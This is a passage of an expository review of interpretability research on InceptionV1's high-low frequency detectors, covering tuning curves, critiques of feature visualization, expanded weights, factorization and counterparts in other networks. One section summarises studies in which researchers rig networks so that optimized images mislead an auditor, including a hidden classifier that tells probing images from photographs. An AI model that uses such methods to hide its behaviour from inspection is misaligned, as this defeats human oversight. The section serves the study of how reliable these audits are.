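| Fires for the same dividing line, whichever side is fine | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fires for fine texture anywhere in its field | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron of the first type has one response peak in a full turn. A boundary detector that ignores polarity has two, and a plain texture detector has a flat curve. A neuron that responds only to the angle of the texture itself would have four, because crossed waves look the same after a quarter turn.

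Schubert and colleagues found that each detector had a clear preference for a limited range of angles and that together the detectors covered the full 360°, as expected from their name. The researchers also swapped the high- and low-frequency sides, which the diversity term had not done.

The claim that the detectors cover every orientation needs some caution, because the group had said the same of the ten curve detectors, and Gorton found that those cover some orientations only weakly. Assuming even spacing, fifteen detectors would be 24° apart, closer than the ten curve detectors at 36°.

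The ratio between the frequencies matters as much as the angle. At a ratio of 1, both sides have equally fine texture, so a high-low frequency detector should not fire at any angle, while a neuron that responded only to fine texture on the right still would. The researchers included the ratio to see how large the difference in frequency must be for a detector to fire and to check that the preferred angle did not depend on it. They plotted the responses to both variables, but their written conclusions concern only the angle.

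"High-Low Frequency Detectors" does not report varying the contrast or average brightness of either side. Brightness could matter because only about 20 pixels of each pattern fit into the neuron's receptive field. If the waves on the smooth side repeat every 80 pixels, the field contains a quarter of a cycle, and that side may be almost uniformly bright or dark. The two sides would then differ in brightness as well as frequency. Shifting the waves from one image to the next would test whether the difference in brightness has any effect.

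### How far to trust optimized images

Of the three kinds of evidence, optimized images have since received the most criticism. Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted a neuron's response better from photographs than from optimized images. Their second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of example images. With a single strongly activating image, participants were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and 64% if it was optimized. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with optimized images. People who had worked with such networks did no better than people who had not.

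These results count against using optimized images alone, but they did not directly test the main argument for optimized images, which is that such images isolate what causes a neuron to activate. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two versions of each, covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels either where this reduced the neuron's activity most or where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the version that activated the neuron more.

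If optimized images show what makes a detector fire, people who have seen them should do well at this task. Crowdsourced participants got 67% right with optimized images, 66–67% with photographs or other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. Two authors who knew the task well did only slightly better. A simple rule of covering the less varied part of the picture got 63% right.

This is good evidence that optimized images give people little special insight into what makes units fire across the network as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the high-low frequency detectors, because a square 90 pixels wide is more than twice as wide as their receptive field and cannot show which side of the field matters. Rotating an artificial pattern inside the field is a much finer test.

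More recent work has cast doubt on the scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range. These contain almost no information about what the neuron detects, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Participants could still see the weakly activating examples and rule out the photograph that resembled them.

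A score above 90% on this task therefore probably overstates how well people understand a neuron. Colin and colleagues did not measure the effect for InceptionV1, so we can't subtract it from the earlier scores. They proposed two harder tasks instead and tried both on six vision transformers. In the first, people click where a feature occurs in a new picture, and in the second, they describe the feature in their own words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from one network trained with labels scored 86 and features from DINOv2 scored 71, even though people were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features.

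That last result shows that an explanation of a neuron can seem obvious and still be wrong. Olah's group called the explanation of the high-low frequency detectors simple and elegant, but the tuning curves are better evidence for it than its elegance, because they could have had two peaks or none.

#### Networks built to mislead

All of these experiments measure what people learn from optimized images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined whether the images reflect what the network does. They altered InceptionV1 so that a neuron responded to feathers in photographs while its optimized image showed a doughnut. The added circuit contained a small classifier that distinguished photographs from images still being optimized with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passed on the feather signal for photographs and the doughnut signal for optimized images. When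 they did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also achieved the effect without a classifier. Optimized images usually activate neurons much more strongly than any photograph does, so they added neurons to a ResNet-50 and made these inactive unless activation exceeded the level photographs produce. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical optimized images, and the network's accuracy did not change. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports a similar manipulation, in which the optimized image for a "wolf spider" neuron came to resemble a Dalmatian while the network still classified 75% of test pictures correctly.

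These examples matter if a company might want to deceive an auditor, but they give little reason to doubt the high-low frequency detectors, because nobody altered InceptionV1 to mislead the people studying it. The photographs and optimized images for neuron 136 also agree, unlike those in the rigged networks.

Geirhos and colleagues got a more relevant result with the unaltered InceptionV1. They optimized images for the categories in its last layer and compared the activity these produced in earlier layers with the activity produced by photographs of the same category. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activity for an optimized cat was no more similar to that for a photographed cat than the activity for a photographed airplane was, so the network processed optimized images and photographs differently before assigning them to the same category.

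The detectors are much less exposed to this problem because only three convolutional layers come before mixed3a, which leaves fewer routes by which an image could activate them. But the experiment covered only last-layer neurons. The same comparison would be easy to make for a detector, by recording activity in conv2d2 for neuron 136's optimized images and its top photographs and checking whether the same neurons were active.

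Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on predicting a neuron's output from only its highest and lowest outputs and the inputs that produce them. Two neurons can share these extremes but respond very differently to other inputs. For neural networks in general, no method using this information can guarantee a better prediction for a new input than guessing the value halfway between the extremes. No method can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the output is nearer the highest or the lowest value.

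If optimized images are the only evidence, the proof applies to the high-low frequency detectors as much as to any other neuron. Tuning curves add to this evidence by recording the output at many angles, including those where it is low. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using optimized images to explore, not to confirm, and always combining them with other methods, such as photographs. Schubert and colleagues had combined them with other methods two years earlier.

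*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualization to a model that predicts activity in the human brain. An image optimized for the fusiform face area, a region already known to respond to faces, was recognizable as a face. The method therefore found the right feature, but the optimized image produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of a face.

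### What the tests leave out

Optimized images and top photographs both show what makes a neuron fire most strongly, but the neuron may behave differently when it fires weakly. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that people's understanding of neurons often does not extend to these weaker activations. They collected more than 130,000 responses on the same two-photograph task across nine networks. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and optimized images were less helpful for every network.

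The researchers then made the task slightly harder for both versions of ResNet-50 by testing people on pictures at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activity instead of the most strongly activating ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were optimized images. Yet activity at the 99th percentile is still high, and the researchers found no sign of a separate cluster of strong responses that might explain the drop.

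This objection affects the detectors more than the others do, because the three tests give consistent results for strong responses but little evidence about moderate responses to ordinary photographs. The tuning curves include weak responses, but only to artificial patterns that the researchers chose.

The group investigated curve detectors more fully in an earlier study. One researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, drawn from every level of a curve neuron's activity, without seeing how strongly each had activated it. Patches that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves, but they were rare. The neuron usually fired weakly or not at all, and many of the patches that made it fire weakly had no obvious curve.

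The researchers then weighted each level of activity by both its frequency and its strength, so that strong responses counted for more. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. Some of the rest came from faint curves that the person sorting the patches had missed. No such figure exists for a high-low frequency detector.

Olah and colleagues wrote that all seven of their arguments about curve detectors could be adapted to high-low frequency detectors "with some tweaking". The later article used most of them, though usually in less detail:

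| Test | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images, with a diversity term | Yes | Yes |
| Photographs with the strongest responses | Yes | Yes, for neuron 136 |
| Photographs across the range of activity | Yes, with hand sorting | Not reported |
| Artificial images at many angles | Yes | Yes |
| A second property of the artificial images | Radius of the curve | Ratio of the frequencies |
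| Changes in colour or brightness | Yes | Not reported |
| Similar patterns that should not fire the neuron | Straight lines and sharp corners | Not reported |
| Rotated photographs | Yes | Not reported |
| Reading the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuilding the neurons with hand-set weights | Yes | Not reported |

The curve detectors set a high standard for comparison, since Gorton described them as probably the best characterized neurons in InceptionV1. Of the missing tests, rotating photographs would probably repeat what the artificial patterns showed about angle. Testing similar patterns would be more informative, especially a plain edge between a bright and a dark area with no texture on either side. If a detector fired strongly for that edge, its name would be too narrow.

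The detectors might also respond unexpectedly to small changes in an image. In the curve study, tiny changes in a drawn curve's angle or radius could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. A tuning curve measured at widely spaced angles would miss such jumps. The high-low frequency detectors could be just as sensitive and still be correctly named, since the curve detectors still responded most strongly to curves.

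The evidence supports the name "high-low frequency detector" well for strong responses. It is less clear how much of a detector's total activity in ordinary photographs comes from patches with a visible change in frequency. Someone could find out by sorting a few hundred patches by hand, as the group did for curve detectors.

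## What the weights show: how the detectors are built and what uses them

Optimized images, photographs and artificial patterns show how a detector responds to the pictures researchers tried, while the weights govern its response to any picture. Schubert and colleagues traced the weights backwards to learn how mixed3a builds the detectors from simpler neurons, and forwards to learn how the next layer uses the detectors.

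### Where the orientation comes from

Schubert and colleagues considered two possible sources for the orientation of a neuron that fires for fine texture on the left and smoothness on the right.

The layer before mixed3a, conv2d2, might already contain high-low frequency detectors. These could be finished detectors whose outputs mixed3a would simply pass on, or small, rough versions that mixed3a would refine. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in the second way. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that each curve detector has positive weights from earlier curve detectors at the same angle and negative weights from those at the opposite angle.

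The other possibility is that conv2d2 contains only neurons that respond to fine texture, or to smoothness, at any angle. Mixed3a would then create the orientation by how it arranges its weights, for example with positive weights from the texture neurons on the left and negative weights from the same neurons on the right.

The researchers call the first route "equivariant→equivariant" and the second "invariant→equivariant". A family of neurons is equivariant if rotating the picture moves the activity from one member to another, and a neuron is invariant if rotating the picture doesn't change its output.

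If the orientation is already present in conv2d2, each of the fifteen detectors should draw on that layer's neurons at its own angle. If mixed3a creates the orientation, all fifteen should draw on the same neurons, and only the arrangement of the weights should rotate from one detector to the next.

The weights fit the second prediction. Most of the conv2d2 neurons strongly connected to neuron 110 in mixed3a fall into two groups. One group has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the other has the reverse. The other detectors also connect to two such groups, with the weights arranged at different angles. The researchers were surprised to find that the groups have the same members for every detector. One group seems to detect fine textures in general, and the other coarse textures.

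A few neurons in conv2d2 do compare the textures on their two sides, so they are the obvious candidates for ready-made precursors. Schubert and colleagues examined the weights from one of these, neuron 181, to the detector mixed3a 70. If the detector relied on the contrast that neuron 181 already picks out, the weights should be positive in a stripe along the dividing line, where the contrast lies. Instead they follow the same pattern as the weights from the fine-texture group, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall. The researchers suggest that this is because neuron 181 responds more strongly to fine texture. The pattern is what one would expect if mixed3a creates the orientation, but this is a single connection, and the positive bias could mean that the detector also makes some use of the contrast from neuron 181.

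InceptionV1 uses the same construction with other inputs. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* describes neurons that respond to black and white on one side and colour on the other. The network builds them from a general colour factor and a black-and-white factor. The paper also describes the reverse, in which oriented colour-contrast detectors combine into neurons that respond to one colour surrounded by another, whatever the angle. High-low frequency detectors therefore needed no special mechanism, because training only had to combine the fine-texture and coarse-texture neurons already in conv2d2 in a pattern that the network also used for colour.

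### Multiplying through the bottleneck

The network does not store the weights the researchers read, because there is a step between conv2d2 and the detectors. The 3×3 part of mixed3a first applies 1×1 grids, which combine the 192 neurons of conv2d2 into 96 intermediate ones at each position, and then applies its 3×3 grids to those 96. Network designers add such a bottleneck because large grids take less computing when they have fewer inputs.

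Bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic, since they have to squeeze a lot of information into a small space. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, therefore prefer to skip over them by multiplying the two sets of weights together:

*E*(*p*, *c*) = Σ *A*(*b*, *c*) × *B*(*p*, *b*), summed over all bottleneck neurons *b*

Here *c* is a neuron in conv2d2 and *p* is one of the nine positions in the 3×3 grid. *A*(*b*, *c*) is the weight from *c* to the bottleneck neuron *b*, and *B*(*p*, *b*) is the weight from *b* at position *p* to the detector. The result, *E*, is called an expanded weight. Suppose a texture neuron has weights of 0.5 and −0.2 to two bottleneck neurons, and the detector's upper-left weights from those neurons are 2 and 1. The expanded weight from the texture neuron at the upper left is then 0.5 × 2 + (−0.2) × 1 = 0.8.

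The group replaces each non-linear step with the closest linear one, then calculates how much a small change in each earlier neuron would change the detector's output. The three non-linear steps here are a normalization step after conv2d2, the pooling step that follows it, and the ReLU on the bottleneck neurons. The normalization step scales down a neuron's output when certain other neurons are strongly active at the same position.

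This shortcut can give the wrong answer. Say a bottleneck neuron has a weight of 1 from a texture neuron and −1 from a smoothness neuron, and the detector has a weight of 2 from the bottleneck neuron. The expanded weights are 2 and −2, which suggests that a smooth patch lowers the detector's sum by 2. In the real network, a smooth patch gives the bottleneck neuron a sum of −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the detector's sum does not change.

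Schubert and colleagues drop the non-linear steps to get a sense of how an earlier neuron's firing would influence a later neuron. They concede that this is "not a great approximation" of how the network behaves. Their tuning curves for the detectors avoid this problem because they come from running the whole network with every ReLU in place. The weights and the curves indicate the same feature, so the approximation is probably not misleading about what the detectors respond to, though it could still be wrong about how much each earlier neuron contributes.

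### Two factors behind all the detectors

A researcher who notices two groups of neurons by eye could be partly imagining them. To check the groups, Schubert and colleagues used one-sided non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns.

Put the expanded weights in a table with one column for each neuron in conv2d2 and one row for each position in each detector's grid. The researchers published the result for six detectors. With nine positions each, that makes 54 rows and 192 columns, or 10,368 weights. The method approximates them like this:

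*E*(*p*, *c*) ≈ *S*₁(*p*) × *C*₁(*c*) + *S*₂(*p*) × *C*₂(*c*)

The channel factors, *C*₁ and *C*₂, give the extent to which each conv2d2 neuron belongs to the first and second groups. The spatial factors, *S*₁ and *S*₂, give the strength and sign of each group's effect at each position. The method is one-sided because the channel factors must be zero or above but the spatial factors can be negative. The approximation needs 2 × (54 + 192) = 492 numbers instead of 10,368.

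The researchers optimized an image for each of the first two channel factors, which are weighted combinations of neurons. The image for the first, the HF-factor, is a generic fine pattern, and the image for the second, the LF-factor, is a generic coarse one. Wherever the HF-factor has a positive effect on a detector, the LF-factor has a negative one, and the spatial patterns of these effects are close to mirror images.

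The presence of two factors is less informative than it looks, because the researchers set out to extract the strongest two. Also, if the spatial patterns are exact opposites, so that *S*₂ = −*S*₁, the formula simplifies to *S*₁ × (*C*₁ − *C*₂). A single factor would then be enough if it could be positive for the texture neurons and negative for the smoothness neurons. The method doesn't allow negative channel factors, so it has to put neurons with opposite effects into separate groups.

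However, the rule does not force six detectors at different angles to share the same two groups, or make the groups respond to frequency rather than something else, so those are findings about the network. Voss and colleagues give the detectors as a prominent example of a whole set of neurons that a few factors can explain, but they do not report how much of the variation in the weights the two factors capture.

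The factors are weighted sums of several neurons each. The researchers factorized the weights from conv2d2 and, reaching one layer further back, those from conv2d1:

| Factor | Layer | Five largest coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| HF-factor | conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
| LF-factor | conv2d2 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| HF-factor | conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| LF-factor | conv2d1 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

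No single neuron dominates either factor. In conv2d2, the fifth coefficient is 59% of the first for the HF-factor and 77% for the LF-factor, so the network spreads the detection of smoothness somewhat more evenly across neurons than the detection of high frequencies. The sizes of coefficients can be compared directly only within a factor, because doubling a channel factor and halving its spatial factor leaves their product unchanged. The HF-factor's larger coefficients therefore don't show that it matters more.

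An optimized image of a fine pattern could come from a factor that responds only to that pattern. To test this, the researchers drew images filled with crossed waves of a single frequency and varied the frequency and the angle. The HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, and the angle had little effect on either. This is the most direct evidence that the factors have no preferred orientation. Some of the remaining sensitivity to angle may come from the test images, since crossed waves look different when rotated by, for example, an eighth of a turn.

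The waves ranged only from one to ten cycles across the image. If the images had the network's usual width of 224 pixels, the finest waves repeated about every 22 pixels, slightly more than the 19-pixel field of a neuron in conv2d2. Feathers and lettering alternate much faster than that. The photographs that activate neuron 136 suggest that the detectors respond to such fine detail, but this tuning curve would not show it. The HF-factor also responds a little to bright green and magenta.

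Schubert and colleagues also suggest that the factors may have come out unusually clean because of the bottleneck, which compresses the outputs of conv2d2 before the 3×3 grids use them, much as the factorization does. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because the 96 bottleneck neurons leave room for many more than two groups, and the researchers found similar factors in other networks that have no such bottleneck.

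### A worked example

A simplified detector shows how two unoriented ingredients produce an oriented response. The numbers here are illustrative, though their pattern has a basis in the real weights. Schubert and colleagues noticed that the columns of weights tend to follow the proportions 1-2-1, as in the Sobel filter, a standard tool in image processing for finding edges in brightness. So let the detector's weights from the HF-factor be:

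| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

The detector's weights from the LF-factor are the negatives of the HF-factor weights in the table. At each of the nine positions, let *h* be the HF-factor's output and *l* the LF-factor's output, both between 0 and 1. The detector's sum is then the total, over the nine positions, of each weight in the table times *h* − *l*. This difference is 1 for fine texture, −1 for a smooth area and 0 for something in between.

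Take a picture with fine texture on the left, smoothness on the right and an intermediate middle column. The left column contributes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The right column contributes (−1 − 2 − 1) × (−1) = 4. The sum is 8, and the detector fires strongly. The next table gives the result for other pictures, along with the output of a second detector whose weights all have the opposite sign:

| Picture | *h* − *l*, row by row | Sum | Fine-left detector | Fine-right detector | Both added |
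|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | (1, 0, −1), (1, 0, −1), (1, 0, −1) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The same, turned 45° | (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1), (0, −1, −1) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Turned 90° | (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0), (−1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turned 180° | (−1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1) | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Fine texture everywhere | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

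The detector does the same arithmetic as a Sobel filter, but on the amount of texture instead of brightness. Two earlier groups of neurons measure that texture.

If the right side in this example were a flat grey that activated neither factor, *h* − *l* would be 0 there and the sum would be 4, half of what a smoothly varying pattern produces. The positive weights from the LF-factor on that side therefore suggest that smooth patterns, like those in the smooth half of the optimized images, add to the response, as long as the ReLU on the bottleneck does not block their effect.

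One can also use it to predict the response to a plain edge between a bright surface and a dark one, with no texture on either. Both sides are smooth, so the left column gives −4 and the right column gives 4. The edge falls in the middle column, where the weights are zero. The total is 0, so a detector built like this would ignore the edge. If a real detector fired strongly at such an edge, the account of its weights would be wrong or incomplete.

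### What the next layer does with them

The last column of the table is the same whichever side has the fine texture. A neuron in mixed3b can get this result by having equal positive weights from two detectors of opposite polarity. Neuron 345, which detects vertical boundaries, is connected in nearly this way. It has strong positive weights, placed along a vertical line, from detectors for a change in frequency across that line in either direction. It also takes input from edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and neurons that respond to the ends of lines. Three other boundary detectors, neurons 376, 368 and 151, have similar weights from detectors that share an angle but differ in polarity.

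Without ReLU, the two detectors would output 8 and −8 for the first picture, and their sum would be zero for every picture. Expanded weights leave ReLU out, so they miss the detectors' combined effect. Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights all the way from conv2d2 to neuron 345 and found that the effect of fine texture nearly vanished. For example, neuron 89 in conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345, but its expanded weights to neuron 345 are close to zero. The expanded weights therefore make the boundary detector seem insensitive to texture, although fine texture can raise or lower its output, depending on what lies on the other side of the line.

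To get around this cancellation, Voss and colleagues suggest calculating the largest influence one neuron could have on another, measuring the influence for a single image, or collecting measurements over many images and sorting them into typical cases. The cancellation does not arise across a single layer, as between conv2d2 and the detectors, because no detector adds up opposite polarities.

The boundary detectors' indifference to polarity also affects what one can say the network has learned. Olah and colleagues explain the usefulness of high-low frequency detectors by pointing to photographs with out-of-focus backgrounds, where polarity tells the sharp object apart from the blurred background. The boundary detectors mostly discard that information. Their weights encode the weaker rule that a change in fineness of detail is a sign of a boundary, which applies both to a sharp bird against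 a blurred hedge and to a smooth vase in front of patterned wallpaper.

#### Negative weights and continuous surfaces

Negative weights from high-low frequency detectors can also be useful. They reduce a later neuron's activation when there is a boundary where the shape it detects should have an unbroken surface. For example, a lamp post has a boundary down each side but none running across it.

Schubert and colleagues illustrate this with neuron 314 in mixed3b, a "double boundary" detector. It has strong positive weights where its preferred shape has a boundary at a given angle, and strong negative weights where a boundary could appear but the object should be continuous. Polarity again makes little difference, but the angle matters a great deal. The researchers inferred this from the weights and do not report testing neuron 314 on pictures with and without a break.

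#### How much of the output goes to boundary detection

The detectors feed many kinds of neurons in mixed3b. The researchers mention neurons for bumps and notches in an outline, for line-like and curve-like shapes, for an hourglass shape, and for a texture surrounded by a different one. To find the main use, they ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the square root of the sum of their squared weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top twenty are involved in some form of boundary detection. On this basis, they call boundary detection "by far the primary" use.

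Only eight of the top twenty neurons are boundary detectors, so the claim depends on how the other twelve are divided among other uses and on how common boundary detectors are in the layer. If a tenth of the layer's 480 neurons were boundary detectors, about two would appear in the top twenty by chance, and eight would be clearly more than expected. The ranking is therefore better evidence that boundary detection is the largest single use than that it is the largest "by far".

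It also measures the size of the weights, and a neuron with large weights from a detector that seldom fires may receive little input from it. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, give a reason to take this seriously. They retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They then chose sets of neurons for one object in the last three layers and blocked the paths between them. This had a negligible effect on accuracy when they chose the neurons by the size of their weights or at random. But accuracy on pictures containing that object dropped sharply when they chose the neurons by a score that multiplies a neuron's activity by its influence on the next layer.

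That experiment concerned late layers and a different task. Weights are easier to interpret in early layers, where more neurons have a clear meaning. The same method also recovered all four neurons of the car circuit that Olah's group had found from weights, so choosing by weight does not always fail. But the activity-based score would be a better way to rank the neurons that use the high-low frequency detectors than weight size alone.

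The boundary detectors may not be the right units of analysis either. Gorton's sparse autoencoder split neuron 376, one of the four examples, into a general boundary feature and one for furry boundaries. The high-low frequency detectors might feed into either feature or both, and the weights to the neuron as a whole are not enough to tell which.

Boundary detectors also appeared in a network with a quite different design. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to exist in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond identically at every angle. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but its version of mixed3b contained boundary detectors resembling the original ones, along with curve and parted-fur detectors. Olah and colleagues count this as a successful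 prediction. The result makes it less likely that the boundary family is an accident of one network, though the comparison did not cover the layer with the high-low frequency detectors.

#### Small weights

All of these readings start from the largest weights. Each detector has expanded weights from 192 neurons at nine positions, and Schubert and colleagues illustrate the two groups with eight of those neurons. The rest form a long tail of small weights. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much this tail matters, and they suspect that polysemantic neurons could make it important. Many small weights can add up to a large effect if the neurons behind them fire together, and a factorization into two groups would leave out most of that effect.

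### Removing the neurons or rebuilding them

*Zoom In* argued that a circuit read from weights is an explanation that experiments can test, since someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. One obvious experiment is to remove the neurons and see what the network can no longer do. Another is to build a copy from the explanation alone and see if it behaves like the original.

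Olah's group ran both tests, but on other neurons. In a 2020 conference talk, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. For the rebuilding test, the group wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors, without copying the trained weights. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handmade detectors responded much like the trained ones to artificial curves of various angles and radii.

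The 2021 article reports neither test for high-low frequency detectors, even though *Zoom In* had included a handmade circuit among the seven arguments it said could be adapted to these detectors. No later study appears to have reported either test, although some have come close.

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a concept from a network's internal activity. Because a probe for high-low frequency might have learned to recognise boundaries instead, the researchers also collected the pictures that most strongly activated 57 boundary and curve detectors. They concluded that the probes could distinguish the two concepts. So a network's activity contains information about changes in frequency that is separate from information about boundaries in general. However, a probe can detect information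 that the network never uses, so this result cannot replace an experiment that removes the neurons.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, developed a method that would suit the rebuilding question. It reduces a network to the sparse set of connections needed to preserve one chosen feature, for images in general or for particular ones. They used it to show how a shape detector arises from simpler parts. Applied to neuron 136, it should keep the connections from the HF and LF groups and remove most others. If it kept many connections from outside those groups, the two-factor account would be incomplete.

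A more direct test would replace a detector's real weights with the two-factor approximation and rerun the tuning curves. The approximation would bypass the bottleneck and its ReLU, so the test would also measure how much that ReLU matters. This would take far less work than the curve detectors did, because it involves one layer and a few hundred numbers.

An even easier test would be to remove the fifteen detectors, by setting their outputs to zero, and record what happens to neuron 345. If the account is right, the neuron should respond much less to a sharp object against a blurred background of the same colour and brightness, and about as much as before to a dark door in a white wall. The network's overall accuracy might hardly fall even if the account were correct, because boundary detectors also use edges and colour, which mark most boundaries well enough. Accuracy on photographs where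 only the blur separates the object from its background would be a better measure. Without such a measurement, there is good evidence that InceptionV1's weights treat a change in frequency as a sign of a boundary, but no direct evidence that its classifications depend on such changes.

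## The same detectors in other networks

If many different networks have high-low frequency detectors, the cause is more likely to be something about photographs than an accident of InceptionV1's design or of one training run. That would matter more to anyone hoping to learn about vision. Olah and colleagues' third claim, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They compared this to biology, where researchers would have little reason to study cells in general if every species had cells with entirely different parts, and would concentrate on a few important species.

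Researchers widely accept universality for the first layer, where networks trained on photographs learn Gabor filters. The dispute is about later layers.

### Counterparts in other image classifiers

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues showed similar neurons in AlexNet, an older classifier with far fewer layers; InceptionV4, a later relative of InceptionV1; and ResNetV2-50, a residual network. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Each match is a single neuron, not a combination of several. The exact orientations vary, but in each network the detectors together cover the full 360 degrees.

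The researchers also repeated their factorization of the weights, though not on quite the same set of networks:

| Network | Training pictures | Depth of the detectors | HF-factor and LF-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | ImageNet | 33% | Yes |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 29% | Yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | ImageNet | 29% | Yes |
| InceptionV4 | ImageNet | 33% | Not reported |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | Not reported | Yes |
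| AlexNet (Places) | Photographs of places | Not reported | Not reported |

Depth is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The narrow range of 29% to 33% is less remarkable for AlexNet than it looks, because AlexNet has only eight layers of weights, so moving by one layer changes the depth by more than ten percentage points.

Depth may also matter less than the width of the receptive field. AlexNet's first layer has 11×11 grids that move four pixels at a time. The next step pools over 3×3 windows with a stride of two, and the layer after that, which contains the detectors, has 5×5 grids. The formula used earlier for InceptionV1 gives these detectors a receptive field 11 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide, close to the 43 pixels of those in mixed3a. Perhaps networks form these detectors as soon as a layer's receptive field is wide enough to compare two textures.

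In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, the factorization gave one factor for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns, with nearly opposite effects at each position. This is better evidence than similar pictures because it concerns how the networks build the detectors. As with InceptionV1, though, the researchers chose to extract two factors, and they applied the method to neurons they had already identified as high-low frequency detectors.

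Nearly all these networks were trained on ImageNet, so they differ much more in design than in training pictures. The exception is the AlexNet trained on places, where Schubert and colleagues found what they called candidate detectors for three directions (down-up, left-right and up-down). Pictures of places probably contain fewer single objects in front of a blurred background than ImageNet does, so the candidates suggest that the detectors do not depend on that kind of photograph. However, rough ground under a smooth sky would provide a similar contrast. Schubert and colleagues accepted that one could imagine an artificial dataset on which the detectors would not form. Training a network on pictures with everything in focus would show how much blur contributes.

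The 2020 essay had already shown examples from VGG19, as well as AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNetV2-50. Olah and colleagues also reported that a couple of low-level features had formed repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. They called all this evidence "anecdotal" and did not know whether such features were the exception or the rule. Ten months later, Schubert and colleagues wrote that high-low frequency detectors "seem to be the rule".

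### What a match by eye leaves open

The evidence for each counterpart is an optimized image shown next to the most similar one from InceptionV1. A layer can have hundreds of neurons, so someone who knows what to look for will tend to find a reasonable likeness. Schubert and colleagues do not report how many detectors each network has, or whether they searched any networks without success. They also show no tuning curves or photographs for the counterparts.

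Olah and colleagues described a related problem, which is that a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dogs' bodies would often fire together, although they detect different things. Similarly, a neuron that responds to fine texture on the left, whatever is on the right, could have an optimized image much like a high-low frequency detector's. Testing both neurons with the artificial patterns used on InceptionV1 would distinguish them.

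Olah and colleagues wanted a rigorous test to have two parts. Researchers would first characterize several features and show that those features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. They would then find the same weights connecting matching features over several layers. The factorizations are a start on the second part, but they cover only the connections into one feature.

### Looking for the concept in ResNet-18

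*High-Low Frequency Detectors* compares neurons. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues instead asked whether a whole layer's activity contains the same information, and which training pictures were responsible for it.

They defined the concept with InceptionV1. For each high-low frequency detector in mixed3a, they took the top 0.001% of ImageNet pictures, about a dozen, ranked by the neuron's strongest response anywhere in the picture. After adding an equal number of random pictures without the concept, they had 362 pictures for training and 20 for validation. They reported needing such a high threshold to get pictures that clearly contained the concept. This fits the earlier concern that the detectors' weaker responses are harder to interpret.

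The tested networks were copies of ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, trained from different random starting weights on a tenth of ImageNet. They classified about 45% of pictures correctly, which the researchers considered enough to have learned meaningful features. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on the output of one layer. A linear probe multiplies each output by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. A positive total means the concept is present.

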